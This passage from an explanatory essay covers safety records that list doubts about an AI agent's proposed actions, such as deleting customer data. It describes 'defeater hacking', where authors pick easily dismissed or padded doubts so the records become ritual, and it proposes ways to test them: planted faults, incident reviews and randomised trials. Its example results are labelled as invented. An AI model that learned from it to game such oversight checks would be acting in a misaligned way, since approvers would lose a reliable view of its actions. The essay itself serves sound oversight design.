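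People can also write the list so that it never causes trouble. Gohar and colleagues call doubts that only make an argument look stronger "confidence-inflating", and they call the wider practice of selecting or misclassifying doubts for this purpose "defeater hacking". For the deletion, this could take several forms:

- An author could choose doubts that are easy to remove, such as "unless the agent has lost its connection to the database" or "unless the backup server is switched off".
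- An author could copy both the doubts and the answers from last month's deletion, including a restore report for a backup that the company no longer has.
- An author could add trivial doubts to raise the count, as with the grades that rise when someone splits one doubt into three.

Copying evidence from another record makes a safety record worthless, but copying only the doubts is often sensible, since actions in the same class are supposed to share a list of them.

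A serious doubt can be easy to miss in a list that looks thorough. One of Haddon-Cave's twelve complaints about military safety cases was that they gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He also recommended an article by the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who warned of cases containing the claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and a reference to a log where the picture is less clear-cut. A summary such as "all doubts addressed" could mislead an approver in the same way if someone had addressed D4 by writing "standard backup procedure, low risk".

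Gohar and colleagues suggest formal criteria for completeness, doubts drawn automatically from logs and past failures, and third-party assessment. These proposals are reasonable, but Gohar and colleagues haven't tested whether they prevent defeater hacking, and nobody seems to have measured how common defeater hacking is.

An engineer can confirm or disprove a specific doubt, which makes it easier to detect when recording doubts has become a ritual, but someone has to check. The company therefore needs a reviewer who gains nothing from a quick approval, and a rule that the author of a doubt can't be the only person who closes it.

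### Checks a company could run

A company could start by counting how many records led to a change in the proposed action. Software would save the action as the agent first proposed it, then compare it with what the company finally did. The count should include actions that someone refused, delayed or narrowed because of a doubt, even if the author made the change before the approver saw the request.

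A low number of safety records that changed something doesn't prove that the records are only paperwork. If none of 300 records changed anything, the true share of records that lead to changes is probably below 1%, but useful records could also have a share that low if faulty actions were rare. The company also shouldn't set a target for this number, because reviewers could meet it by asking for trivial changes.

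Planted faults test the definition more directly. The company could use harmless copies of 100 old deletion requests. In half of them, chosen at random, the record would show a successful test restore, and in the other half a failed one. Here are two possible results, both invented:

| | Approved after a successful restore | Approved after a failed restore |
|---|---|---|
| Ritual record | 48 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
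| Useful record | 48 of 50 | 15 of 50 |

In the first row, the content of the record made almost no difference. With 50 requests in each group, the test could have missed a real difference of up to about 10 percentage points, but even that would be a very weak response to a failed backup. The company would need to repeat the test for other doubts, since approvers may take D4 seriously and ignore D5.

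The company could also compare its records with later incidents. If a deletion destroys imported contracts, the entry for D5 helps to show what went wrong:

| Entry for D5 before the incident | What probably failed | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Not on the list | The search for doubts | Add D5 to the list for this action class |
| Listed and marked as removed | The evidence, or the judgement about it | Improve the comparison of imported records |
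| Listed as open, but the deletion went ahead | The approval | Find out why an open doubt didn't stop it |

The last row is the clearest sign that the record has become a ritual, unless someone had knowingly accepted the risk for a good reason. H73 began in that row. Incidents are rare, though, and they provide no evidence about harmful actions that the record prevented.

To find out how much harm a safety record prevents, the company could leave it out for a random share of actions. Neither surgical study included such a comparison. Leaving out the safety record would be reckless for actions on the 40,000 customer records, but acceptable for low-risk actions that the company can easily undo, such as deleting scratch files. The software's automatic checks would stay on for every action, so the groups would differ only in the safety record and the time people spend on it.

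Such a trial may need many actions. Suppose 1% of actions without a record are mistakes, and the company wants an 80% chance of noticing if the record halves that rate. It would need about 4,700 actions in each group, which would take less than ten days at 1,000 actions a day. If only 0.1% are mistakes, it would need about 47,000 in each group, which would take roughly three months.

Someone also has to search both groups equally hard for mistakes. A record makes mistakes easier to find afterwards, so actions with one could appear to go wrong more often because people catch more of the errors. A record that makes no difference for actions on scratch files might still matter for actions on customer data, where there is more to doubt and approvers may read more carefully.

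These results would give the company grounds for removing entries from its lists, which organisations seem to find hardest. The company could give every required doubt an expiry date, after which someone has to justify keeping it. That person shouldn't drop a doubt just because it has never changed an action. D4 might come up hundreds of times before a backup turns out to be useless, so it is better to ask whether a failed restore would still stop the deletion.
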